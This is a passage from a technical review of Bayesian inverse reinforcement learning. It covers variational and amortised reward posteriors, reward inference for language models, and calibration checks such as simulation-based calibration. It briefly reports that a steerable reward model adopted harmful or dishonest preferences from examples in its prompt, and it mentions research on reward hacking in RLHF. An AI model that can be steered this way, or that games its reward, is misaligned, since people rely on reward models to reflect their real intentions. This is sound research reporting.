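*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies AVRIL's objective in this setting. Its method, AVA, first released in 2024, adds two outputs to a transformer: a Q-value for every possible next token, and the mean and standard deviation of a reward for the text so far. One version learns from good responses alone, and another learns from pairs in which a person preferred one response, by raising the probability of the chosen response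 and lowering that of the rejected one.

To test the learned rewards, Cai and colleagues measured how often the preferred response in a pair received the higher reward. They used three datasets and two small models, GPT-2 and BART. The pairwise version beat the better of two standard methods in all six comparisons, by 0.01 to 5 percentage points. Removing both the reward prior and the link between rewards and Q-values lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 9.5 points, so this part of the AVRIL objective seems to help. The benefit was smaller when they used the rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. On the helpfulness dataset, 97% of comparisons with a model trained on an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward were ties.

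The same objective can train a small language model to imitate a larger one. *X-KD* (Cai and Yuan, 2026) adds AVRIL's KL and λ terms to existing methods for this task, so that the student model has to stay consistent with a reward inferred for the teacher. With the smallest student, the summarisation score rose from 13.62 to 13.81 and the translation score from 26.61 to 26.73, while accuracy on school mathematics problems stayed at 12.35%. Cai and Yuan acknowledge that the results are sensitive to λ, as AVRIL's behaviour on grids would suggest.

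Neither study checks whether the reward's standard deviation is correct, and both use a single Q-function, which is what makes AVRIL's standard deviation unreliable. When they start from a pretrained model, they also compute the Q-values from its token probabilities. These probabilities don't determine the level of the Q-values, which affects the implied reward, so the conversion picks one of many rewards that fit the same text equally well. The method may still be a good way to train a model, but its reward distribution is poor evidence of what a person or a teacher model values.

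In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer the reward a language model learned during fine-tuning. They avoid Q-values by treating a whole response as one action. For each prompt, they take one response from the fine-tuned model and one from the original, and assume that the learned reward is higher for the fine-tuned model's response. The reward is linear in a fixed numerical representation of the text, and the likelihood comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which needs no sum over all possible responses. They fit a Gaussian over the reward weights, treating the weights as independent, by maximising a true ELBO.

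In the main experiment, they fine-tuned models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward. With Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, the inferred reward ranked 75% and 77% of held-out pairs correctly. The predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 4 to 5 percentage points on average. The predicted preferences between responses are therefore well calibrated, but this does not test whether the posterior over the weights has the right width.

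Bou and colleagues also divide the data into five rounds and use each round's posterior as the next round's prior. Compared with a single round, this made the posterior far narrower (the log-determinant of its covariance fell from −196 to −897), while accuracy on pairs was about the same (75% against 76%). They interpret the narrowing as reduced ambiguity about the reward, but there are less encouraging explanations. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive together or in rounds, so if both fits used the same pairs, the difference must come from the approximation. The five-round fit also had five times as many optimisation steps. If the single round used only a fifth of the pairs, some of the narrowing comes from having more data.

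When Bou and colleagues trained the original 1-billion-parameter model on the mean reward from the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by producing broken fragments of text. Training it on rewards from later rounds produced fluent responses and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward.

The posterior's variance was useful for detecting unusual inputs. When irrelevant keywords were added to some prompts, the variance of the reward separated the affected responses from the others with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.63 to 0.71 for the mean reward and 0.55 to 0.58 for the toxicity classifier. The variance also correlated at 0.989 with a response's distance from the training data. Much of that correlation follows from the model's form, because the variance of a linear reward grows with the square of the features. A high variance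 therefore shows mainly that a text is unlike the training examples, which is a good reason for caution but does not show which rewards remain plausible.

Other researchers use variational posteriors to make reward models harder to exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, replaces the Gaussian with Weibull distributions, which allow only positive values and can keep most of them near zero.

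## Amortised inference: training a network once to replace repeated computation

MCMC and ordinary variational inference start again for every new set of demonstrations. A hospital that wanted a reward posterior for each of its 200 doctors would have to run the sampler or the optimiser 200 times. Amortised inference trains a network that approximates each posterior in a single forward pass, so all the cases share the computation used for training. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) contrasts it with iterative inference, which optimises a separate approximate posterior for each data point.

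Papers on reward learning use the word "amortised" for at least four different things:

| Computation that the network replaces | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A separate reward estimate for every state | State and action | Distribution over the reward there |
| Planning again for every reward | θ and the current situation | The demonstrator's action |
| Computing the partition function for every θ | θ | log Z(θ) |
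| Inferring a posterior for every demonstrator | A set of demonstrations | Distribution over θ |

AVRIL, for example, uses one encoder network for all states, but it must be retrained for each new demonstrator. The same is true of *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), which extends AVRIL to learn from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops together. *MAVRL* presents its objective as a single ELBO that needs no manual balancing, but its algorithm has two adjustable weights, one on the KL divergence and one on the term that links rewards to Q-values. The second resembles AVRIL's λ, so there is the same reason to doubt the width of the posterior, at least when the evidence comes mainly from demonstrations.

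### Amortising the demonstrator's planning

*Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) studies people who choose one continuous action at a time, such as how far to throw a bean bag. The unknown θ describes the person's perceptual uncertainty, prior beliefs about the target, motor variability and costs. There is usually no formula for the best action, the one that minimises expected cost, so an MCMC sampler would need to run a numerical optimisation for every trial at every step.

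Their network takes θ and a sensory measurement and outputs the best action. It learns without solved examples. Each training step draws values of θ and measurements, estimates the expected cost of the network's actions from random samples, and adjusts the network to lower that cost. Training took 10 minutes. Drawing 20,000 posterior samples for a person with 60 trials then took 10 seconds, because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo could use the network's gradients.

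For a quadratic cost, the best action has a formula, so the network can be checked against it. Across 100 simulated datasets, the posterior means computed with the network were as close to the true parameters as those computed with the formula. This supports the network-based estimates, though the paper compares the full shape of the posteriors only in single examples.

The method also exposed an ambiguity that faster computation can't remove. Someone who throws short may believe targets tend to be near, or may dislike overshooting. In a simulation where the cost was effort, 45 trials at each of two levels of perceptual uncertainty separated beliefs from costs better than 90 trials at one level, because beliefs matter more when perception is poor, while the cost function stays the same.

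For whole trajectories, the equivalent is a policy that takes θ as an input, as recommended in the section on variational posteriors for bounding log Z(θ). Straub and colleagues had an easier task because their model adds noise with a known distribution to a single action, so there is no sum over trajectories. They also amortise only the demonstrator's computation, so they still have to run MCMC for each new person.

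### Reusing partition functions and solved tasks

The partition function does not depend on the demonstrations, so log Z(θ) computed for one environment, starting point and destination can be reused for every demonstrator who makes that trip. In the earlier example of a city's roads, computing log Z(θ) on a grid of 10,000 values of θ took 28 hours. Once those values are stored, an analyst can compute another driver's posterior using only arithmetic, by adding up the rewards of the driver's trips at each grid point and subtracting K log Z(θ).

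With more weights, a full grid is impossible, so the analyst has to interpolate. Bhattacharya does this with a Gaussian-process method, which he credits to earlier work by Park and Haran. The estimates at different parameter values can run in parallel, and most of the algebra happens once, so each later value of log Z(θ) takes little computation. A neural network trained by regression could also do the interpolation. With either method, the number of demonstrations still multiplies any error in log Z(θ).

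Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, reuse solved tasks instead. They assume that the analyst already has demonstrations from several training tasks whose rewards are known, for instance because doctors wrote down the goals of treatment. The likelihood of a demonstrated step under a candidate reward R is then a weighted average over all the training steps:

p̂(s, a | R) = Σⱼ wⱼ(R) · K((s, a), (sⱼ, aⱼ))

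K is large when the two steps are similar, and the weight wⱼ(R) is large when R is close to the reward that produced training step j. The weights sum to one. The estimate is not properly normalised, but the missing constant is the same for every R, apart from effects at the edges of the state space, so it cancels. The sampler does not need Z(θ) or any planning.

The method's weak point is that it may have too few training rewards. Mandyam and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates on rewards that explain the behaviour, but only if the training rewards cover the whole space of rewards as the data grow. In one test on a 2 × 2 grid, the training rewards were (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and the true reward was (0, 0, 0, 1). With the Gaussian kernel they use, the ratio of the two weights depends only on the difference between the first two states' rewards. The likelihood therefore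 carries no information about the other two states, yet the paper reports a posterior concentrated near the truth in all four. The published formula can't produce that result with independent priors, so it must come from the prior or from some detail of the implementation.

In general, J training rewards can inform at most J − 1 directions in the space of rewards. On a 5 × 5 grid with 25 unknown rewards and three training rewards, the posterior mean identified the right goal but was wrong in other states. Mandyam and colleagues attribute the errors to kernel methods scaling poorly with dimension, but the shortage of training rewards would be enough to explain them.

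Their test on simulated sepsis treatment suits the method better because it has four training rewards and only three unknown weights. With fewer than 1,000 demonstrated steps, policies based on the posterior generally lost less reward than AVRIL's. Giving AVRIL a prior fitted to the training tasks did not reliably close the gap, and its results varied much more.

### From a set of demonstrations straight to a posterior

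Meta-IRL with probabilistic context variables, from 2019, was an early attempt to generalise across demonstrators. Mandyam and colleagues describe this line of work as learning a reward function that takes a description of the task as an extra input, so it can adapt to new tasks similar to the training ones. The method returns a single reward function for each task rather than a posterior.

Neural posterior estimation does return a posterior. It belongs to simulation-based inference, a family of methods that need only the ability to simulate data. Applied to rewards, it has five steps:

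1. Draw θ from the prior.
2. Simulate K demonstrations by a demonstrator whose reward parameters are θ.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times, keeping each θ with its demonstrations.
4. Train a network q(θ | demonstrations) to give high probability to the θ behind each set, by minimising the average of −log q(θ | demonstrations).
5. Feed in the real demonstrations and read off the posterior.

*Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes* (2026) describes the procedure as supervised learning on simulated pairs. The output can be the mean and covariance of a Gaussian, or a normalising flow, a network that transforms a Gaussian into a more complicated distribution.

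The one-feature example from the section on variational posteriors shows why this works. In that example, the prior on θ is a standard normal, and 8 of 10 demonstrations have the feature. Out of 10,000 simulated demonstrators, about 950 would produce exactly 8 demonstrations with the feature. The values of θ that generated those 950 results are draws from the true posterior, which has a mean of about 0.94 and a standard deviation of about 0.59. A network that outputs a Gaussian learns to output this mean and standard deviation when the input is 8, and different values when the input is 3 or 10. When the demonstrations are complicated, hardly any two simulated sets are identical, so the network has to generalise from similar ones.

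The same conclusion follows from the loss. Writing D for a set of demonstrations, the average of −log q(θ | D) over simulated pairs equals

E_D[ KL( p(θ | D) ‖ q(θ | D) ) ] + E_D[ entropy of p(θ | D) ]

The second term does not depend on q, so minimising the loss brings q as close as possible to the posterior, on average over simulated demonstrators. Neither Z(θ) nor the evidence appears in the loss. The method requires only that we can draw simulations for any value of θ, which *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) gives as the only requirement for such methods in general.

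In IRL, most of the computation goes into meeting that requirement, because each simulated demonstrator has to plan. If a backward pass is possible, it gives exact simulations but also computes Z(θ). Otherwise, the simulations come from an approximate planner, whose errors carry over into the posterior. If the planner never finds C in the four-trajectory example, even a perfectly trained network will underestimate the probability of θ₁, as happens when a sample omits C.

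Training can require a large amount of planning. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx, 2024) trained a network to infer three parameters of a model of quick decisions, using 3.2 million simulated datasets (100,000 batches of 32). Planning that many times would take about 20 seconds for the small robot on an 8 × 8 grid, at a billion updates per second, but about a year for a city where each plan takes ten seconds.

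A policy that takes θ as an input would remove most of this computation, since it replaces planning with a forward pass. *Amortized Thompson Sampling and Efficient Information-Directed Sampling for Simulator-Based Design* (2026) combines a policy of this kind with a posterior network, though it uses the policy to choose good actions for sampled parameters rather than to simulate demonstrators.

Training on simulations lets the analyst use almost any model of the demonstrator. If a program can simulate the behaviour, a demonstrator who forgets options, treats similar routes as one or gets tired is no harder to handle than one who follows the maximum-entropy model. However, no published study appears to have used neural posterior estimation to infer rewards in IRL, and the evidence on its accuracy comes from other kinds of model.

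### Covering every plausible reward or settling on some

Maximising the ELBO minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(q ‖ p), whereas neural posterior estimation minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(p ‖ q). The forward divergence is very large if q gives almost no probability to values that are plausible under the posterior, so q spreads out to cover them all. The reverse divergence penalises q for including implausible values, so q may concentrate on one group of plausible values and miss the rest.

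*Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) gives the example of inferring the angle of a throw from its distance. A ball that lands 13 metres away could have left at a low or a high angle but not at one in between. Similarly, a demonstration might fit a reward weight near −2 or near 2. Suppose the posterior is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means of −2 and 2 and standard deviations of 0.5. The single Gaussian that minimises the forward divergence has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.06. It covers both peaks but puts 37% of its probability between −1 and 1, where the posterior has 2%. Minimising the reverse divergence gives a Gaussian on one of the two peaks, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, and puts almost no probability on the other.

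*Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (Mittal, Bracher and colleagues, 2025) compares the two objectives on standard statistical models, using networks that read a whole dataset and output a posterior over the model's parameters. The table gives results for the version with a transformer and a normalising flow. Distances are squared Wasserstein, and lower is better throughout.

| | Prior | Forward KL | Reverse KL | MCMC |
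|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, linear regression, 100 inputs | 202.6 | 43.3 | 29.4 | 18.7 |
| Prediction error, nonlinear regression, 25 inputs | 831.6 | 539.3 | 102.6 | 98.1 |
| Distance from MCMC posterior, linear regression | 13.53 | 5.64 | 4.90 | – |
| Distance from MCMC posterior, nonlinear regression | 36.46 | 36.32 | 36.00 | – |
| Distance from MCMC posterior, mixture of two clusters | 4.01 | 1.20 | 3.00 | – |

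The forward objective did better on the mixture, where the posterior has a second peak because swapping the labels of the two clusters explains the data equally well. The reverse objective did better in high dimensions, and Mittal and colleagues recommend it for prediction.

Two things limit how far this result applies to rewards. First, on nonlinear regression, the reverse network predicted almost as well as MCMC, but its parameter samples were barely closer to MCMC's than samples from the prior were. Many parameter values give the same predictions there, just as many rewards give the same behaviour, so good predictions do not show that a posterior over parameters is accurate. (MCMC may also have missed some peaks, and Mittal and colleagues call the distance a crude measure.) Second, the reverse objective contains the log-likelihood, which was easy to compute for all of their models. In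 maximum-entropy IRL, the log-likelihood contains log Z(θ), so the reverse objective brings back the problem that simulation had avoided.

### A reward model that learns from examples in its prompt

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, amortise preference learning for language models. An ordinary reward model has fixed preferences after training. Theirs reads N example comparisons in its prompt and then judges a new pair of responses by the standard that the examples imply. The unknown is the probability z that the first response is the preferred one, and the output is a Beta distribution over z. Its mean follows the Bradley–Terry formula, and a separate score sets how concentrated it is. The training loss is

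−E_q[log z] + (λ/N) · KL( q ‖ uniform distribution )

where z refers to the response that the person actually preferred. The result is a posterior over one preference probability and not over reward parameters.

With a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a benchmark of chat, safety, code and mathematics rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 70.2% without any examples, so the examples are more useful for steering the model than for improving its accuracy. When the examples favoured harmful or dishonest responses, the model followed the reversed standard up to 89% of the time. In another test, Hong and colleagues reversed a fraction of the examples and checked whether the model's judgements on moral dilemmas reversed in the same proportion. The average discrepancy was 0.099 with 8 examples and 0.076 with 64. In a separate comparison with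 32 examples, the discrepancy was 0.25 without the KL term and 0.10 with it.

These tests concern the mean of the Beta distribution, whose width is less informative. Hong and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the concentration, which works like a count of observations, equals 2 + N/λ for N examples. At their preferred λ of 0.1, this is 12 for one example and 162 for 16. Repeating the calculation for a pair on which people disagree changes only the mean. An ideally trained model's confidence would therefore be the same whether the examples settle the question or are irrelevant to it. With 16 examples, that confidence would match 160 direct votes on that pair.

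### The amortisation gap

A network that serves every dataset may serve each one slightly worse than a separate fit would. For a method that maximises the ELBO, the shortfall splits into two parts:

log evidence − ELBO(network's q) = [log evidence − best ELBO in the family] + [best ELBO in the family − ELBO(network's q)]

The first bracket is the error from using a simple family of distributions. The second is the amortisation gap, which arises because the network uses one set of weights to produce q for every input. In the one-feature example, the best Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 0.55 when 5 of the 10 demonstrations have the feature and about 0.65 when all 10 do. A network too simple to vary the standard deviation would produce a Gaussian that is too wide in the first case and too narrow in the second, even though the Gaussian family fits both reasonably well.

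In experiments by Mittal and colleagues on linear regression with 100 inputs, the reverse objective with a normalising flow gave a prediction error of 29.4 when a transformer processed the data and 76.4 when a simpler network called DeepSets did. The objective and the type of flow were the same, so the difference comes from how well each network extracts information from the data.

With few parameters and plenty of simulations, the gap can be small. Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx compared their network with MCMC on 471 simulated datasets of 200 decisions each. The two methods were about equally accurate for all three parameters. For one parameter, the average posterior standard deviation was 0.112 with the network and 0.111 with MCMC. For another, the time a person spends on anything other than deciding, the network's posterior was roughly a quarter wider, with an average standard deviation of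 0.015 compared with 0.012.

The usual remedy is to refine the network's answer for the dataset at hand. Millidge and colleagues suggest this refinement only when the amortised estimate is known to be poor. Mittal and colleagues found that optimisation converged much faster when it started from the network's guess than from a draw from the prior, but they were optimising a single best value rather than a posterior. One could refine a reward posterior without computing Z(θ) by starting the training loop of Ingraham and Marks from the network's mean and standard deviation.

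### Demonstrators unlike the simulated ones

A network is reliable only on data that resemble its training simulations. Suppose that, in the one-feature example, all 100 of a person's demonstrations have the feature. With a standard normal prior, only about one simulated demonstrator in 18,000 is that consistent, so a training set of 10,000 probably contains none. The exact posterior is still well defined, and MCMC would approximate it, but the network has to extrapolate, and its output doesn't show this.

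Real people also differ from the model in ways that no value of θ can reproduce. MCMC then gives the correct posterior for the wrong model, which may be misleading but is at least predictable. A network can add its own error because it wasn't trained on such inputs. Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx note that this makes amortised methods more susceptible to misspecification than MCMC. When they added outliers to the training simulations, drawn from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values fairly often, the network tolerated a much larger share of bad data before its estimates broke down. An analyst of rewards could similarly simulate demonstrators who sometimes act at random, overlook options or have different values of β. Training this way makes the estimates somewhat less precise when the real data are clean.

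Another remedy is to train on real datasets. The reverse objective allows this because, unlike neural posterior estimation, it doesn't require the θ behind each dataset. Mittal and colleagues tested both on data from smooth random functions that the assumed regression model could only approximate. With a normalising flow, the prediction error was 8.56 for the forward objective and 0.12 for the reverse one, and training the reverse network on data from such functions lowered it to 0.055. Most of the gap between the two objectives probably isn't due to the mismatch between model and data, since the forward network also did badly on nonlinear regression when the model was correct. The fall from 0.12 to 0.055 is cleaner evidence that realistic training data help.

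### Overconfidence

A flexible network trained on a limited number of simulated pairs can give posteriors that are too narrow for new data, even though the forward objective tends to cover all plausible values. The network can lower its training loss by memorising which θ went with which demonstrations, and it then puts narrow spikes around the memorised values. With perfect training and unlimited simulations, the posteriors would be too wide if anything.

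Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, shows empirically that machine-learning approximations can make statistical conclusions overconfident. Delaunoy argues that overconfidence is worse than underconfidence, because a posterior that is too narrow can rule out the right theory, while one that is too wide may fail to rule out a wrong one. The same asymmetry applies to a robot deciding whether to ask before acting on an inferred reward.

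A basic precaution is to hold back some simulated pairs and stop training when the loss on them begins to rise. Delaunoy proposes two stronger ones. The first, "balancing", regularises the network during training towards posteriors that are calibrated or slightly too wide. In the thesis's experiments, balanced methods were often close to calibrated or underconfident. The second is a Bayesian neural network, which averages over many settings of its weights, so the posterior widens where the simulations leave those weights uncertain. It suits slow simulators because it works with few training samples, which are usually all that is available when each simulated demonstrator has to plan.

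An amortised method makes overconfidence easier to detect. Simulation-based calibration, which the next section covers, requires posteriors for hundreds of simulated demonstrators, and a trained network can compute them almost instantly.

### When training a network is worth the cost

Suppose an MCMC run needs 10,000 planning passes for each demonstrator, and training a posterior network needs 3.2 million. If planning takes up most of the computation, the network saves computation once there are more than 320 demonstrators. For a single demonstrator, it would take 320 times as much computation as MCMC and probably give a less accurate answer. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) makes the same case for medical statistics, where training a network upfront is worthwhile because analysts repeat the procedure as patient groups change.

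A posterior network should also be compared with forms of amortisation that need less computation. With two weights and a fixed trip, a stored grid of 10,000 values of log Z(θ) serves any number of drivers, so training a network would never save computation over the grid. A network becomes attractive when θ has too many dimensions for a grid or interpolation, when many people act in the same environment, or when the model of the demonstrator is easy to simulate but has no usable likelihood.

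The network generally has to be retrained for a new road map, a new set of features or a different range of β, unless the simulations already included such changes and the network takes them as inputs. *CogFormer* (2026) takes this approach for models of human cognition. Its single network handles many variants of a model without losing much accuracy compared with networks trained for one variant. Doing the same for rewards would require simulating demonstrators in many environments, with separate planning for each.

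## Checking a reward posterior and diagnosing its failures

Most of the errors described so far can't be seen in a method's output. A variational fit converges just as smoothly when its policy has never found trajectory C, and an amortised network returns a normal-looking distribution for demonstrators unlike any in its training data. It makes sense to test the computation first, because a strange reward weight or a poor prediction is hard to interpret until the analyst knows the computation works.

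### Comparing with an exact answer on a smaller task

The most informative check is to shrink the task until a backward pass can compute Z(θ) exactly. A grid of θ values then gives the whole posterior if there are only one or two weights, and MCMC can supply a reference if there are more. The analyst runs the approximate method on the same demonstrations and compares its means, standard deviations, correlations and predicted actions with the reference. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives this use as one reason to keep slow MCMC methods, since the reference also shows which family of distributions would fit the posterior.

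The reference also needs to be checked. MCMC users usually run several chains and compute R̂, a statistic that is close to 1 when the chains agree. But Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Posterior SBC* that R̂ can miss bias in funnel-shaped posteriors, which often arise when parameters share an unknown scale.

A small task can also be too easy to test sampling well. If trajectories have three steps with five possible actions at each, there are only 125 action sequences, and a thousand random draws will find nearly all of them. The earlier task with 20 yes-or-no choices is a better test because its good trajectories are rare but the exact answer is still easy to compute.

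The comparison should cover several values of K, because a method's posterior can have the right width for one number of demonstrations and the wrong width for another. A quicker check, which needs no reference, is to duplicate every demonstration and fit again. In the one-feature example, going from 10 demonstrations to 20 in the same proportions should reduce the posterior standard deviation from 0.57 to 0.46. AVRIL's posterior would not narrow, and neither would the posterior from a variational fit that uses one policy for all θ.

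### Simulation-based calibration

The full-sized task has no exact answer, but an analyst can choose a true θ, simulate demonstrations and see whether the posterior recovers it. One such trial shows little. As *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes, a random draw has a 5% chance of falling outside a 95% interval, and a posterior that is much too wide will contain the truth more often than a correct one. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, turn the idea into a proper test by repeating it with true values drawn from the prior:

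1. Draw θ from the prior.
2. Simulate K demonstrations by a demonstrator with reward parameters θ.
3. Run the method on them and draw L values from its posterior.
4. Count how many of the L values are below the true θ. This count is the rank.
5. Repeat N times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

Given the demonstrations, the true θ and a draw from the correct posterior have the same distribution, so the rank of the true θ among L posterior draws is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to L. In the one-feature example, a run might start with θ = 0.4 and produce 6 demonstrations with the feature. If 58 of 99 posterior draws are below 0.4, the rank is 58.

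The table shows the rank counts to expect from 1,000 simulated demonstrators when the posteriors are approximately normal. Each column covers a fifth of the possible ranks. If the method is correct, each count has about a 99% chance of falling between 167 and 233.

| Posterior that the method returns | Lowest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest fifth | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
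| Correct | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0.90 |
| Standard deviation half the correct value | 337 | 113 | 101 | 113 | 337 | 0.59 |
| Standard deviation twice the correct value | 46 | 260 | 388 | 260 | 46 | 0.999 |
| Too high by half a standard deviation | 366 | 231 | 177 | 136 | 90 | 0.86 |
| The prior, ignoring the demonstrations | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0.90 |

A U-shaped histogram means the posteriors are too narrow, a hump means they are too wide, and a slope means they are biased. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 simulations per bar, so five bars need about 100 simulated demonstrators. They also advise thinning MCMC output before counting, because correlated draws cluster and produce spikes at both ends even when the sampler is correct.

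The last row of the table shows that a method that returns the prior passes the rank check perfectly, just as it passes the coverage check. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, solve this by ranking a quantity that depends on the data as well as on θ, and they recommend the likelihood. In the four-trajectory example, the candidate with the higher likelihood is the true one in 69% of cases. That candidate also makes up 69% of draws from the correct posterior but only 50% of draws from the prior, so the new ranks reveal the fault.

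The likelihood contains Z(θ), which the analyst may be unable to compute. Any other quantity that combines θ with the demonstrations is also valid. The demonstrations' reward minus the average reward of a fixed set of trajectories is one such quantity, and it doesn't require the partition function. In the four-trajectory example, this difference ranks the two candidates in the same order as the likelihood, whichever trajectory the demonstrator chooses.

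Simulation-based calibration also depends on the simulator. Modrák and colleagues explain that a method passes when the simulator, the model and the inference algorithm agree. Suppose the same planner generates the simulated demonstrations and estimates Z(θ), but never finds trajectory C. After a demonstration of A, the method will give θ₁ a probability of 0.63 instead of 0.81. It will still pass, because no simulated demonstrator ever chooses C. Only a comparison with an exact answer or a different planner would reveal the error.

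Errors can also cancel if a method is biased in one direction for some rewards and in the other direction for others. Säilynoja and colleagues therefore concentrate the test on the region relevant to the observed data. They draw θ from the posterior for the real demonstrations, simulate new demonstrations, and fit the model again to both sets together. The ranks of the original draws among the new posterior draws should again be uniform. This version also helps when a broad prior includes extreme rewards on which the method fails but which the real demonstrations rule out. It takes almost no time with an amortised network that accepts the larger set of demonstrations, but MCMC requires a separate run for every simulated set.

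### Coverage

The same simulations give the coverage of the credible intervals. Coverage is easier to report than a histogram but less sensitive. In the table above, a bias of half a standard deviation lowers the coverage of 90% intervals only to 0.86. With 100 simulated demonstrators the standard error is 0.03, so the drop is hard to detect. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) makes fuller use of the simulations by comparing actual and nominal coverage at 20 levels between 0.5% and 99.5%.

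Delaunoy describes a simple correction for wrong coverage, which is to report intervals at a different level. When the standard deviation is half the correct value, the method's 99.9% intervals contain the truth about 90% of the time, so the analyst can report them as 90% intervals. This corrects the average width but not the shape of the posterior, and it assumes real demonstrators behave like the simulated ones.

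Average coverage can also hide large differences. *Simulation-based population inference of LISA's Galactic binaries* (2025), a study of gravitational waves, warns that intervals may cover too often in some regions and too seldom in others. For rewards, 90% intervals might contain the truth 99% of the time in states the demonstrator never visited and 81% of the time in states they visited often. With equal numbers of both, average coverage would still be 90%. Computing coverage separately for visited and unvisited states, and for small and large K, can reveal these differences.

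### Predicting held-out demonstrations

Simulations cannot show whether the model suits real people, so the next check uses demonstrations held out from fitting. To score a method, the analyst averages the probability of a held-out demonstration over posterior draws of θ, then takes the logarithm. A method scores very low if it puts almost all its probability on behavior that differs from the demonstration.

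In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the MCMC sampler's score on 100 held-out trajectories rose as it received more demonstrations. Its predictions also became more certain, whereas AVRIL's tended to become less certain. With very few demonstrations of Lunar Lander, AVRIL's average log-probability for the expert's actions was about −10, or roughly one chance in 20,000. Guessing at random among the four actions would have scored −1.4.

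Computing this score for the maximum-entropy model requires Z(θ) for every draw, and underestimating Z(θ) inflates the score. The earlier sample, which contained A, B and D but not C, gives A a probability of 0.35 under θ₂ instead of the correct 0.10, and gives C a "probability" of 2.6. A useful check is therefore to add up the probabilities of a few good trajectories and see whether the total exceeds one.

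### Changing the prior, β and the alternatives

Even a correctly computed posterior depends on choices that the demonstrations cannot determine. The only way to find out how much these choices matter is to change them and refit. The results below come from doing this in the one-feature example, where 8 of 10 demonstrations have the feature.

| Change | Posterior mode | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
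| None (β = 1, prior standard deviation 1) | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Prior standard deviation 2 | 1.21 | 0.70 |
| β = 2 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Every demonstration counted twice | 1.08 | 0.46 |

Doubling β lowers the inferred weight because the choices depend only on the product βθ. In the approximation that *Inverse Reward Design* uses, β is instead an exponent on the whole likelihood, including its partition function. It therefore acts as the number of demonstrations, and doubling it has the effect shown in the last row. Anyone who reuses code with a parameter called β should check which role it has.

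The posterior also depends on the set of alternative trajectories. In the four-trajectory example, adding copies of A or C, or removing C, produced posteriors for θ₁ between 0.62 and 0.87. A conclusion that survives reasonable changes of this kind probably rests on the demonstrations. If a weight's posterior matches whatever prior the analyst chooses, the demonstrations contain no information about that weight.

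### Why good imitation does not show a good posterior

Papers on IRL often judge a method by whether a policy trained on the reward it infers performs as well as the demonstrator. This is a sensible test of imitation. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that the inferred preferences don't have to match the demonstrator's real intentions as long as they help with imitation.

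But a policy depends on very little of the posterior. In the one-feature example, the variational fit with one shared policy has a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.59, but it predicts that the demonstrator chooses the feature with probability 0.68, close to the correct 0.71, and the best action is the same. Similarly, Bajgar and colleagues found that AVRIL's intervals were overconfident on their grids, but that with enough demonstrations it matched the expert in two larger tasks, Lunar Lander and motorway driving.

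Poor performance is safer to interpret than good performance. If a policy based on the posterior mean does badly in the environment where the demonstrations took place, even with plenty of data, something is wrong with the posterior, the planner or the model of the demonstrator.

### Rewards that no demonstration can separate

An exact posterior would still have two problems that better computation cannot solve. The first is that different rewards can produce identical behaviour. Potential shaping, described in the first section, is one source of this. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, list another, S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for particular outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. For example, if a barrier is up half the time, a crossing that gives a reward of 10 when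 the barrier is up and 0 when it is down is equivalent to one that always gives 5.

The likelihood is constant along these directions, so only the prior shapes the posterior there. An independent Gaussian approximates such a posterior badly. Suppose a driver dislikes paying a toll on entering a bridge and another on leaving it. Everyone who enters also leaves, so the driver's choices reveal only the sum of the two weights. If each weight has a standard normal prior and the demonstrations determine the sum with a standard deviation of 0.1, the posterior standard deviation of each weight is 0.71, and the correlation between them is −0.99. The independent Gaussian that maximises the ELBO gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.10, so its 90% intervals would contain the true weight only 18% of the time.

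*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* found a similar dependence using MCMC on a 3 × 3 grid. The demonstrator always headed for a final state with a true reward of 10, but the posterior also allowed mildly negative rewards for that state. Its reward could be negative only if other rewards were negative as well, because the demonstrator might have been escaping from even worse states. Separate intervals for each state would not show this dependence.

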